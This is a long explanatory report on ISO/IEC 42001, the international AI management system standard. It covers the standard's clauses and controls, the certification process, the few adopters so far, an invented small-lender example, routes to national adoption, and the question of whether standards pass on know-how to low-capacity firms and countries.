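# Do international AI management standards change what firms and countries with little technical capacity do?

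## What ISO/IEC 42001 asks for and how a certificate is issued

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for how an organisation manages its use of artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write standards through committees of national delegates, published it in December 2023. It applies to companies, public agencies and charities of any size, whether they build AI systems or buy them. An organisation that follows it can pay an outside audit firm to check its work and issue a certificate stating that the organisation meets the standard.

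Many of the organisations that could adopt ISO/IEC 42001 employ no data scientists, and many of the countries that could promote it have few auditors and no AI regulator. There is little direct evidence on whether adoption changes how these organisations control risk or only what they keep on file. The standard shares its basic design with older ones for quality, information security and food safety, which researchers have had far longer to study.

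### Management system standards

Most standards that people notice in daily life set requirements for objects. ISO's *Conformity assessment* explains inspection with the example of a fire extinguisher, which has to meet specified criteria and is checked by an inspector at regular intervals. A management system standard applies to an organisation rather than an object. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as a framework for running an organisation effectively, managing its risks and reaching its goals.

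A technical limit for credit-scoring software might be an error rate below 5 percent. A management system standard instead requires the lender using the software to choose a measure of error, decide which values it will accept, take the measurement at intervals it chooses, and act when the figure is out of range. This cycle is usually called Plan-Do-Check-Act. ISO's catalogue entry for ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), presents the standard as a way of managing AI across an organisation rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications.

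The cycle runs through seven clauses. Clauses 4 to 7 cover planning and preparation, clause 8 covers operation, clause 9 covers checking and clause 10 covers correction. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out that ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security have the same structure. A company that already holds one of those certificates will find most of the headings familiar.

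### The clauses in order

India's national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces the international text without changes. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

Under clause 4, the organisation identifies its role towards each AI system (provider, producer, customer and so on), lists its stakeholders, and decides the scope of its management system. The scope may cover only part of a larger company, so a firm can hold a valid certificate for one department while its riskiest system runs in another.

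Clause 5 requires top management to set an AI policy, provide the resources, and make named roles responsible for keeping the management system in line with the standard and reporting on how the system performs.

Clause 6 contains most of the analysis that the standard requires. The organisation first sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then designs a risk assessment that would give "consistent, valid and comparable results" if repeated. The assessors identify risks, estimate their consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, judge how likely each risk is, and rank the risks against the criteria. To treat the risks, the organisation picks controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. Management then approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk.

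In a second exercise, the AI system impact assessment, the organisation asks how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It documents the answer and takes it into account in the risk assessment. The guidance includes the question of whether an AI system can keep people from getting loans, grants or insurance. ISO and IEC have also issued a separate guide to these assessments, which gives adopters another document to buy and understand. UNI's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025) describes the guide's scope as covering how and when to perform the assessments and how to document them.

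Clause 7 covers money, people, awareness, communication and records. The organisation must determine what skills its AI work needs, make sure that the people concerned have them, and keep evidence. This rule is sensible but circular for an organisation without expertise, which has to judge what expertise it lacks. A note to the clause allows hiring or contracting competent people. Under another note, the amount of paperwork can vary with the organisation's size and the competence of its staff.

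Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out what it planned. It must perform the risk and impact assessments at set intervals and when something significant changes, run the controls, monitor whether they work, and keep control of relevant products and services that come from outside. Clause 9 adds measurement, internal audits by people who can be objective and impartial, and a periodic review in which top management must consider audit results and performance trends. Under Clause 10, when the organisation finds a nonconformity (a requirement it has not met), it must deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check whether the same fault exists elsewhere, and later review whether the remedy worked.

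Behind the clauses stands Annex A, a reference list of 38 controls under nine headings.

| Heading in Annex A | Controls | One of them, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Write an AI policy |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Record the data that each system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess and record possible effects on individuals |
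| System life cycle | 9 | Define tests and the criteria for using them |
| Data | 5 | Set data quality requirements and make sure the data meet them |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Give outsiders a way to report harm |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keep each system within its intended use |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Check that suppliers fit the organisation's own approach |

Adopters need not use all of the standard's controls, and can add others or design their own. They must produce a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including some and excluding others. One acceptable reason for leaving a control out is that the risk assessment did not show a need for it. So if a weak organisation's assessors overlook a risk, they will also have a documented reason for skipping the control that would have dealt with it.

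Of the 38 controls, 25 require the adopter to document something, such as a policy, plan, process or result. A few also require the adopter to ensure something, for instance that data meet the quality requirements or that staff use a system as intended. Nobody can investigate a failure without records, but an organisation that is good at producing documents and bad at everything else could still meet many of the controls.

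### What the standard leaves open

ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a required level of accuracy, fairness or safety. It comes closest in Annex B, the guidance on putting the controls into effect, but even there the adopter chooses both the measure and the value to aim for. In an example in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, an organisation decides that the F1 score is a suitable measure for its system and then sets the value it expects the system to reach. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged. Annex B recommends drawing on expert advice and on how well people did the task without AI, but an adopter need not justify departing from these recommendations.

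The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation does what it planned and achieves the results it planned, so an organisation that fully achieves a modest plan counts as effective.

There is a good reason for this, since one text has to serve hospitals, banks, carmakers and farms, and no single error rate would suit both a film recommender and a tumour detector. Organisations with specialists can fill the gaps better than a standards committee could. In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, the data protection officer Henry Davies calls the standard "light on detail" and expects it to help organisations already developing their own frameworks more than those looking for a complete template. Most low-capacity organisations are in the second group.

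Other instruments examine the AI system itself. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a detailed questionnaire that an assessor uses to examine the technical properties of one AI application. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes adding security diagnoses to ISO/IEC 42001 audits, states that the standard does not certify that a deployed AI system is safe or secure.

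Laws and regulations can still impose hard limits. The organisation must identify the legal requirements that apply to it, and its AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from the Estonian standards body, stresses that the standard does not replace laws and regulations. If a regulator has set a ceiling on errors or banned a practice, the management system should include that rule. In a country with no rules on automated lending, a lender that adopts the standard has only the targets it sets itself.

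### From the standard to the certificate

ISO publishes the standard but does not certify anyone, so the common phrase "certified by ISO" is wrong. It also forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification. Certification bodies do the audits, and the organisations they audit usually pay them. ISO's *How to become a certification body* recommends that these bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that audit management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI.

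Accreditation bodies check that certification bodies are competent and impartial. The national accreditation body of the country where the certificate originates is usually responsible. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another and recognise one another's work, so an accredited certificate from one country can be accepted in another. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has run this arrangement since 1 January 2026, when it replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and its counterpart for laboratories. According to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026), regional groups, including AFRAC for Africa and SADCA for southern Africa, continue to support the evaluations.

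IAF's *What is certification* describes accreditation as voluntary in most countries, so an audit firm that no one has checked can sell a certificate that names the same standard. Customers who know about IAF CertSearch, a global database, can look up a certificate there. The database includes only accredited certificates, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*.

The first audit has two stages. NSAI, Ireland's national standards authority and also a certifier, describes Stage 1 as a readiness check in which auditors review the documents, the scope, management's commitment and the design of the controls. In Stage 2 they check whether the system works in practice. According to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026), from KPMG's Swiss certification arm, auditors at this stage interview system owners, check that controls operate in the technical environment, and examine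 performance monitoring, internal audit results and management reviews. If they find nonconformities, the organisation has to correct them within a set time and show evidence before the certifier decides whether to issue the certificate.

NSAI bases the length of an audit on the number of employees involved with AI, then adjusts it for factors such as regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive uses and reliance on third parties. A very small firm therefore starts from a short audit, and a small firm that buys a high-stakes system from a vendor should get a somewhat longer one.

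A certificate lasts three years, during which auditors return about once a year for a surveillance audit. KPMG's surveillance audits cover pre-selected control objectives and check whether the organisation is reassessing its risks and continuing to improve. A recertification audit then starts the next cycle. Stage 2 and the surveillance audits are the auditors' chances to discover that a management system exists only on paper. KPMG offers technical validation of the AI model, including checks for bias and robustness, separately from the audits.

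### Low-capacity adopters and the three tests of transfer

A low-capacity adopter is a firm, public body or country that lacks the staff, money or institutions to meet a standard's requirements without outside help. A village clinic may meet every requirement with help from a capable ministry or a supplier, while a much larger firm without help may not.

What matters for such an adopter is transfer of practice, meaning a lasting change in what people do that lowers a risk. Three tests, each harder than the one before, show how far it has gone:

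1. The documents exist. There is a policy, a risk assessment, a Statement of Applicability, perhaps a certificate.
2. People carry out the routines. Somebody reads the logs, and the review meeting takes place even in a busy month.
3. The hazard falls and stays down. Fewer people come to the harm that the system was supposed to prevent, and this is still so after the consultant has left.

An organisation that passes the first test but fails the second is compliant only on paper. It can also pass the second and fail the third if its staff consistently check the wrong thing. The standard's definition of a control includes a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". The standard formally covers the third test, since adopters must verify that their risk treatment works, but they do so against criteria they wrote themselves.

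The three tests also require different evidence. Someone can settle the first by reading the files for an afternoon. The second requires observation, or records that are tedious to fake. The third requires figures on the harm itself from before and after adoption, preferably with figures from similar organisations that did not adopt the standard, because hazards also fall for unrelated reasons.

The tests also apply to countries. A country passes the first when its national standards body publishes ISO/IEC 42001 as its own standard, which can take a few months. The second depends on whether firms, auditors and public buyers in the country use the standard, and the third on whether its citizens suffer less harm from AI systems.

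### An invented example: a lender with 30 staff

Suppose a lender in a low-income country has 30 employees and makes small loans to market traders, farmers and salaried workers. (The lender and its figures are invented.) It buys credit scores from a foreign vendor, whose model recommends approval or refusal. Nobody at the lender can inspect the model. An investor has asked the lender to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The model may harm borrowers by recommending refusal for people who would have repaid, or approval for people who then end up with debts they can't repay.

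| Requirement | Paper version | Real version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "AI governance at head office" | The scoring model and every branch that uses it |
| Policy and roles | The director signs a template that names the IT officer in every box | One loan manager has the authority to suspend the model, and the branches know it |
| Competence | Staff attend an hour of slides and sign a sheet | A local statistician comes in for a few days a year, and loan officers practise spotting odd scores |
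| Risk assessment | A consultant's list of 40 general AI risks, nearly all "medium" | A short list headed by the real worry: the vendor built the model on salaried borrowers |
| Impact assessment | "The system promotes financial inclusion" | Staff compare refusals across traders, farmers and salaried workers, and telephone some of the people refused |
| Statement of Applicability | The whole life-cycle heading excluded as "the vendor's job" | Controls on building the model excluded, those on testing and monitoring kept, with reasons |
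| Suppliers | The vendor's brochure, in a folder | A contract under which the vendor announces model changes in advance |
| Monitoring | The software keeps logs that nobody opens | A monthly count of refusals and defaults by type of customer |
| Internal audit | Somebody completes a checklist the week before the auditor comes | A manager from another branch pulls 20 loan files and asks the officers how they decided |
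| Management review | Minutes copied from last year | The directors look at the figures and change something, such as the cut-off score |
| Corrective action | "Staff reminded of procedure" | Staff find the cause, fix it and check again three months later |

Each entry in the middle column produces a document with the right title. The entries on the right mostly take staff time, but one also depends on the vendor. Under the guidance on suppliers, the lender should require the vendor to take corrective action if the model does not perform as intended. A lender with 30 staff can send a letter requiring this. If the vendor ignores it, the lender can change vendors, restrict its use of the model, or have a loan officer review every refusal.

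Because the standard sets no fixed accuracy level, the result of monitoring depends on the level the lender chose. Suppose the lender still has the files on 1,000 loans that its officers granted before it bought the model, and that 100 of those borrowers defaulted. A clerk runs the old applications through the model, which correctly flags 60 of the 100 bad loans but also flags 60 borrowers who repaid and would have been turned away. The F1 score is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of twice the correct flags, the false flags and the misses. Here that is 120 / (120 + 60 + 40), or about 0.55. If the lender had written down 0.5 as its acceptable value, the model passes. If it had written 0.6, the model fails and the lender has to act on the shortfall, but either value is compatible with a certificate.

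The result also depends on whose harm is counted. If a default costs the lender $100 and a good loan earns it $20, then refusing those 120 applicants saves $6,000 and gives up $1,200, so the model clearly benefits the lender. But if 300 of the 900 good borrowers were market traders, and 45 of the 60 wrongly flagged people were among them, the model would turn away 15 percent of reliable traders and 2.5 percent of other reliable customers. A risk assessment that considers only the lender's losses would miss this difference. The impact assessment is meant to catch it, but can do so only if someone counts the wrongful refusals in each group.

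Knowing whether the hazard stays low is harder still, because once the lender starts following the model, it never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a few of them anyway. If the lender gets 400 applications a month from people much like its old borrowers, the model rejects about 48, and the lender could pick eight of these at random and grant the loans. After a year it would have 96 test cases, enough to estimate the share of good borrowers among the refused to within about ten percentage points. On the earlier figures, the test loans would cost about $3,800, roughly a sixth of what the model saves the lender in a year. If the vendor replaces the model in the eighth month, the lender has to start collecting test cases again.

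## Who has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 so far

Three years after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, few organisations hold a certificate. Most of the holders described below are technology companies, consultancies and well-funded public bodies. A small firm without technical staff, such as a 30-person lender with no data scientist, would be an unusual applicant.

### How many certificates there are

The annual ISO Survey is the usual source for certificate counts, and it includes only certificates from accredited certification bodies. The latest edition is the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001, according to Global ACI's October 2026 announcement, *ISO Survey 2025*. The headline totals are for standards with far more certificates, especially ISO 9001, which had 1,611,729 valid certificates at the end of 2025.

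An unofficial count from NovelVista, which sells training courses, puts the number of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 at about 350 by mid-2026. NovelVista credits "industry compilations" without naming the compilers, so the figure is at most a rough guide to the order of magnitude. A compiler who relies on press releases misses every firm that never issued one, and may include certificates from unaccredited audit firms. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the standard would still be rare compared with older ISO management standards, whose 2024 totals appear in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024*.

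| Standard | Subject | Certificates | Certificates for each one in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Quality | 1,474,118 | about 4,200 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security | 96,709 | about 280 |
| ISO 22000 | Food safety | 59,521 | about 170 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI | about 350 (mid-2026, unofficial) | 1 |

Age explains part of the gap, since ISO 9001 goes back to 1987 and the standards for information security and food safety to 2005.

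Between 2023 and 2024, the number of certificates for two older standards rose sharply, by 76 percent for ISO 9001 and 104 percent for ISO/IEC 27001, but much of the rise probably came from a change in reporting. Johnston (2025), in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*, describes how a new rule led certification bodies to enter their certificates in the CertSearch database, which GlobalSTD credits as its source. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, tells German certifiers in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that they need not upload anything, and warns that doing so voluntarily may be inadmissible because the data end up outside the EU. German certificates may therefore be missing from the totals. A future jump in the count for ISO/IEC 42001 could likewise come from new reporting rather than new adopters.

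### Where the certificates are

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, report that the accreditation bodies, certification bodies and certified organisations are almost all in the Global North. They call uptake minimal across sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and most of South and Southeast Asia, but give no count to support this. They write for the Eticas Foundation, which audits AI systems and wants funders to pay for more such audits, so they have a stake in showing that existing arrangements fall short.

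American, British and Dutch bodies have accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001. Lagonsin (2026), in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*, counts four certification bodies accredited by the joint Australian and New Zealand system.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard define the Global South as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, which leaves out China. China held 651,851 ISO 9001 quality management certificates in 2024, or 44 percent of the world total. If Chinese firms adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as widely as they adopted ISO 9001, they will hold the largest share of its certificates too.

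Older management standards have also spread beyond rich countries. India had 95,007 certificates for ISO 9001 in 2024 and Brazil had 18,536. For ISO 37001, the anti-bribery standard, Peru came second in the world with 2,359 of 9,952 certificates, behind Italy, and Indonesia came third. Certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard and the closest relative of ISO/IEC 42001, are spread less evenly. The United States had 4,260, Mexico 475 and Brazil 373. The thin spread of ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore be partly a matter of time, although the record of ISO/IEC 27001 is not encouraging.

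Organizations have adopted AI without waiting for certification. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a record of 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Across the Global South, they found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use over the past decade.

In richer countries, the known certificate holders tend to employ their own engineers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate covering four of its AI services in November 2024. KPMG (2025), which also sells audits against the standard, obtained one for its international entity after member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States had obtained theirs. Dynascale, a smaller Isle of Man technology group that makes AI and workforce software for hotels, shops and shipping companies, obtained ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in one combined audit, and the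 auditors raised no nonconformities (Isle of Man Today, 2026).

### Adopters in Africa, the Balkans, India and the Gulf

Snode Technologies, a company in Pretoria, sells cyber defence that uses AI. In July 2026 it announced that it had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001 after an assessment by the audit firm SanCert. It said it was among the first South African organisations with a certified AI management system, according to a company release on ITWeb, *Snode achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI governance* (2026). Snode already has the technical staff to defend other companies' networks, so it is not an example of a firm with little technical capacity.

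The same goes for Sorsix, which the certification company SGS lists in its *Digital News* as the first certified company in North Macedonia. Sorsix has a national health system in production, so it must already have been able to build and run software that hospitals depend on. AI Spectrum India's *KPMG in India receives ISO 42001 Certification for Artificial Intelligence Management* (2025) reports that SGS certified KPMG's offices in Gurugram and Noida. KPMG is a global consultancy that advises others on controls.

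Two of the best-known public adopters are in rich Gulf countries. In March 2026 BSI certified the Saudi Standards, Metrology and Quality Organization, the national standards authority, which uses AI in its laboratories to help validate data. An authority that issues standards should be able to follow one. Bahrain's Council of Representatives, the elected chamber of its parliament, is a more interesting case because AI is not its business. SGS's *Certifying the First Legislative Body Worldwide Against ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) presents the AI certificate as one of several management certificates the chamber has received. The chamber therefore had people who knew what auditors ask for.

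None of these organisations is a low-capacity adopter. Their certificates show that firms and public bodies outside Europe and North America can pass the audit, but are weak evidence that a district hospital or a small lender could. Press releases are a poor way to find small adopters, though, because a clinic that passed an audit with a donor's help might have nobody to write one.

### How a country can adopt the standard

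Governments can encourage or require organisations to use the standard in several ways, which differ considerably in cost and in how binding they are.

The easiest way for a country to adopt the standard is to publish its text as a national standard, as the Bureau of Indian Standards did in 2024 without changing it. Firms can then buy the standard at home and regulators can cite a national document, but nobody has to do anything differently. A country that stops there may be engaging in what development researchers call isomorphic mimicry, which means copying the outward form of capable institutions without gaining their ability to do the work.

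A regulator can also cite the standard in law or guidance. If a guideline only recommends the standard, a firm with no other reason to pay for an audit will probably not buy one. If a law accepts the certificate as evidence of compliance, firms have a strong reason to get it, but the regulator then depends on the quality of audits it doesn't carry out.

Procurement works faster, because a ministry can require the certificate from everyone who bids for its contracts, and firms that depend on those contracts will respond. But perhaps only 350 organisations in the world are certified, so if a small country made the certificate compulsory for bidders tomorrow, it might have no local company that qualified, and the contract could go to a foreign vendor. A ministry could avoid this by giving bidders a few years to comply, or by asking for particular routines, such as monthly error counts, instead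 of the certificate.

Finally, a government can have its own agencies certified, as Saudi Arabia did with its standards authority. The agency then has to examine the AI it uses, and other agencies get a local example to learn from. The certificate covers only that agency's systems.

Local certification also needs local auditors and someone to check them, and India has begun to arrange this. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's national accreditation body, NABCB, lists what a certification body must show to be accredited to audit AI management systems. One item forbids certifiers to advise the clients they certify on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. This keeps audits independent, but many countries would struggle to staff even one group of specialists, and the rule means they need at least two, one to help firms prepare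 and another to audit them.

Firms don't have to wait for this, because they can hire foreign auditors. SGS, a Swiss company, had certified KPMG's Indian offices by December 2025, four months before the date on the checklist. A firm in a country with no AI auditors can do the same if it can afford the fees. Richer places are meanwhile adopting the rules for auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, as well as the standard itself. Japan made ISO/IEC 42006 a national standard on 20 August 2026, according to JSA's *JIS Q 42006* (2026), and CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026) gives 10 October 2026 as the end of a public enquiry on a European edition.

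### What buyers and European law ask for

Certificate holders mostly present certification as a way to reassure customers. AWS describes its certificate as assurance for the companies that build on its services, and KPMG's Indian firm expects its certificate to give clients and regulators confidence. Many certified companies sell AI or advice to other businesses, which need some way to judge suppliers whose systems they can't inspect. But these are sellers' accounts of what buyers want, and they don't show how often buyers have turned down a supplier for lack of a certificate.

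Legal demand comes mainly from the EU's AI Act, which also binds foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. The act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as scoring people's credit and screening job applicants. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for such systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). SGS has told its customers that they have "more time to prepare", so they also have less reason to hurry.

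An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not satisfy those duties. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies wrote at the European Commission's request and that the Commission has accepted. The European bodies are writing their own quality management standard, prEN 18286. Nemko, a certification company, says the draft was released in November 2025. A separate standard makes sense because ISO/IEC 42001 lets companies set their own targets, and a law meant to protect borrowers can hardly let lenders do that.

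Adopters have not always distinguished following ISO/IEC 42001 from complying with the EU AI Act. Most of the early adopters that BSI consulted expected the standard to put them largely in line with the Act. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) gives ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of a harmonised standard, although its own table of the EU's requests and the corresponding standards omits it. Some of a company's work for ISO/IEC 42001, such as its risk assessments, logs and named roles, will probably be useful for the AI Act, but the company would still have to show that each high-risk system meets the law's requirements.

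### What early adopters changed

BSI's consultation is among the few accounts of how firms approach implementing the standard. Adams, in *Lessons from businesses on implementing ISO/IEC 42001 in practice*, reports that most early adopters expected it to fit into their existing processes fairly easily. Many already complied with ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 27001. They planned to look for gaps in their policies and adjust those policies instead of writing new ones. Some regarded AI as just another source of risk to add to the information security system. Many expected to comply with the "spirit" of the standard without building a whole new management system.

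These are expectations gathered by BSI, which sells the standard and certifies against it, and Adams does not say how many firms they come from. The firms' worries are more informative than their confidence, since BSI had little to gain from publishing the worries. The firms did not know how to manage the risk from suppliers whose AI they used, and planned to ask those suppliers what safeguards they had. They also wanted benchmarks for risk, but Adams concedes that there is very little data for making them. The invented lender faced both problems, and experience with older management systems evidently does not solve them.

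Reyero Lobo and colleagues look more closely at a single company, the logistics firm TVS Supply Chain Solutions. Three employees of its British arm, TVS SCS UK, co-wrote the study. Its in-house AI team built Sidekick, an assistant inside Microsoft Teams that answers employees' questions by searching company documents and passing the relevant passages to a language model. The company already had formal management systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and the environment.

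The team first compared the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 with the company's existing practices. They sorted the clauses into eight groups and marked three as needing particular attention: AI risks, monitoring and measurement, and continual improvement. The five unmarked groups include leadership and policy, responsibilities, and awareness and training. A firm with no management system would have to start work on all eight.

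TVS SCS UK could build on its information security routine, which rates each risk by likelihood and impact, to assess AI risks. Keeping the list of risks current was harder because AI changes so quickly, so the team started a library of research papers on AI performance, safety and regulation. Employees can read the papers in full or ask questions about them through Sidekick. The library is a real addition to what the company does, but it depends on people who can tell a useful paper from a poor one.

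For monitoring, the company records how many messages employees send to Sidekick, how many people use it, how long it takes to answer, and the number of messages per session. It can break message volume down by department and job title. None of these figures would reveal a wrong answer. If Sidekick gave warehouse staff an outdated safety procedure, the number of messages would stay the same, or might rise as people asked again. Reyero Lobo and colleagues treat the usage figures as a starting point and mention channels for reporting quality or safety incidents as a possible next step. For continual improvement, they plan regular interviews with the groups of employees who stand to gain most from the assistant.

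On the three tests of transfer, the company has the documents and has begun some of the routines. Its monitoring has not yet produced any evidence on whether Sidekick causes less harm than it would have without the standard.

### Whether anyone has measured a change

No published study seems to have measured what people in an organisation do differently after ISO/IEC 42001 certification, or whether its AI systems cause less harm.

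The closest thing to follow-up evidence comes from audits. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, and Dynascale's auditors raised no nonconformities. A clean audit can result from good controls, but also from a lenient auditor or undemanding targets. If the controls were already good before the company applied, certification did not cause them. Researchers call this kind of pre-existing difference between certified and uncertified organisations a selection effect. It is a particular risk here because early adopters are often firms that already knew how to do the work.

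The lack of evidence is partly due to how little time has passed. Even AWS, certified in November 2024, does not face its first recertification audit until late 2027. Before-and-after comparisons are also difficult because they need records from before a firm began to prepare, and firms often start keeping such records only because the standard requires them. TVS SCS UK developed its monitoring of Sidekick as part of its AI management system, so its figures start only with the change a researcher would want to evaluate.

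## Three views of what a standard does for a weak adopter

Because there are no measurements of what ISO/IEC 42001 changes, people's expectations of it depend on what they think standards do in general. Some think a standard passes know-how from experienced firms to inexperienced ones. Others think it mostly produces paperwork that a firm can show to outsiders while working as before. Still others think the result depends on how well the demands match what the adopter can manage, and on whether anyone helps, checks and pays.

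The main texts behind these views are about AI laboratories, American schools and hospitals, and national economies. A small lender that buys its credit scores from abroad resembles none of these, so each argument has to be extended somewhat to cover it.

### Standards as know-how

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), published four years before ISO/IEC 42001, makes a detailed case for governing AI through international standards. Peter Cihon, then a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, worried that countries and laboratories racing to build AI would neglect safety, and he wanted to address this through existing institutions. He says little about small firms, but because they have the most to learn, they would gain the most if the mechanism he describes works.

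One view is that a standard passes on know-how. Experts write down what works, and a newcomer who follows the text can skip some of the trial and error. Members of international standards committees generally have to give technical reasons for the changes they want, and consensus does not require unanimity, so a committee can settle arguments that might otherwise last for years. A firm that has learned a routine from a process standard can also apply it to its next product. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, makes a similar argument in the foreword to the *World Development Report 2025*, where he writes that standards "diffuse know-how" and stand in for reputation where people have little trust in one another.

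For the invented lender with 30 staff, the most useful part of the standard may be the questions the lender has to consider. Its loan officers know their customers, but it might not occur to them that the vendor can change the model without telling anyone, or that a model can look accurate overall and still treat market traders badly. ISO/IEC 42001 makes the lender consider both its suppliers and the effects on groups of people, so someone there has to read the questions even if the lender answers them badly.

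The next step is demand for the standard, and Cihon lists several sources of it. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments that regulate a product have to use the international standard where a suitable one exists. This probably adds little demand for ISO/IEC 42001, because the agreement covers only products and their related processes. Public procurement and multinational companies have a wider reach. Multinationals ask their contractors to follow the standards they use themselves, and they often find it cheaper to apply one set of rules everywhere than to keep track of many.

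A company that has to follow a costly rule at home also has a reason to want its foreign rivals to follow it. Cihon gives the example of DuPont, which lobbied for a worldwide ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States had regulated them. Courts and insurers can add to the pressure, since following a standard can help a firm defend itself in a lawsuit and lower its premiums. The investor that wants a certificate from the lender may have to answer for the AI used by the companies it owns. The investor's request gives the lender a reason to ask the vendor for information it would never have volunteered.

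Finally, repetition turns the requirements into habits. Cihon gives four ways a standard can change a culture. Its criteria set expectations. By adopting it, an organisation accepts that outsiders have a stake in what it does. People who repeat a practice come to treat it as routine. And developers can build the requirement into the tools, for instance with a safety checklist that a researcher must complete before the software will train a model. This last way might suit the lender best, because a loan officer needs no statistical training to use software that will not send a refusal until she types a reason. The yearly audit helps with the other three. A manager who would have dropped the monthly review during a busy spring knows that an auditor will ask for the minutes in June.

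The older standards have spread widely. Cihon reports that by 2017 nearly 40,000 information security certificates were in force in 159 countries, and more than 360,000 certificates for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, were in force in 171. ISO 14001 had also reached average firms that did not market themselves as green. Ordinary firms can evidently pass the audits, which matters for weak adopters. But the figures only count certificates, and Cihon concedes that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems. He thinks its narrower success should temper expectations of AI standards.

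In his own theory, he warns more specifically that some standards work only if someone enforces them. These enforced standards, which include ISO 14001, require a firm to spend money on preventing harm to other people, as a pollution standard does, so the firm can save money by quietly ignoring them. He classes ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 as network standards, which pay for themselves because everyone gains by doing things the same way.

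ISO/IEC 42001 covers both know-how that firms want for their own benefit and know-how they may adopt only under outside pressure. A lender that uses a model to decide which traders get loans loses money when the model approves people who then default, so it has a strong reason to use the standard's guidance on avoiding defaults. When the model turns away reliable traders, most of the loss falls on the traders. By Cihon's reasoning, know-how about defaults should spread with almost no outside help, while know-how about wrongful refusals needs a buyer, regulator or auditor who insists on it.

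Since 2019 the discussion has mostly turned to other matters. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that people broadly agree that standards are important for the safety of the most advanced AI, but leave unclear what they mean by "standards" or which type they need. Brookings (2024), the Washington think tank, says the United States, China and the European Union now treat standards as critical to their technology strategies. It wants a standards system better able to deal with AI's effects on society, but warns that governments could damage the bottom-up, research-driven process that makes standards useful. These concerns do not cover what happens after a small firm buys a standard.

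The text of ISO/IEC 42001 may also hold only limited know-how. The World Bank opens its report with a major success for standards, the shipping container. ISO fixed the container's dimensions, strength and stacking rules in 1965, and trade among advanced economies rose by a cumulative 1,240 percent over 15 years. A port that bought the right crane benefited even if nobody there understood why those dimensions were chosen. ISO/IEC 42001 gives adopters no such dimensions to copy. An experienced bank can choose a sensible error limit because it can draw on its own staff and unpublished records. The World Bank lists trade and foreign investment among the channels that spread the know-how embedded in standards, so a firm that has the text but no contact with experienced firms may be missing the important know-how.

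The know-how also comes mostly from high-income countries. *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards*, an interview with the World Bank report's team on the website of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, reports that high-income countries sit on 84 percent of ISO's technical committees and low-income countries on 7 percent. This is partly because many of the specialists work in high-income countries. But a committee on which nobody has run a small lender will struggle to know which steps such a firm can safely leave out.

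The authors also say that firms that adopt standards grow faster and export more, and that certification adds most to sales in low- and middle-income countries. Defenders of the know-how view can fairly cite this as evidence that demand works, but it is weaker evidence that anyone learns anything. The authors explain the gains by saying that the certificate signals quality to foreign buyers, and a signal can bring in orders whether or not the factory has changed. There may also be a selection effect.

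### Standards as paperwork

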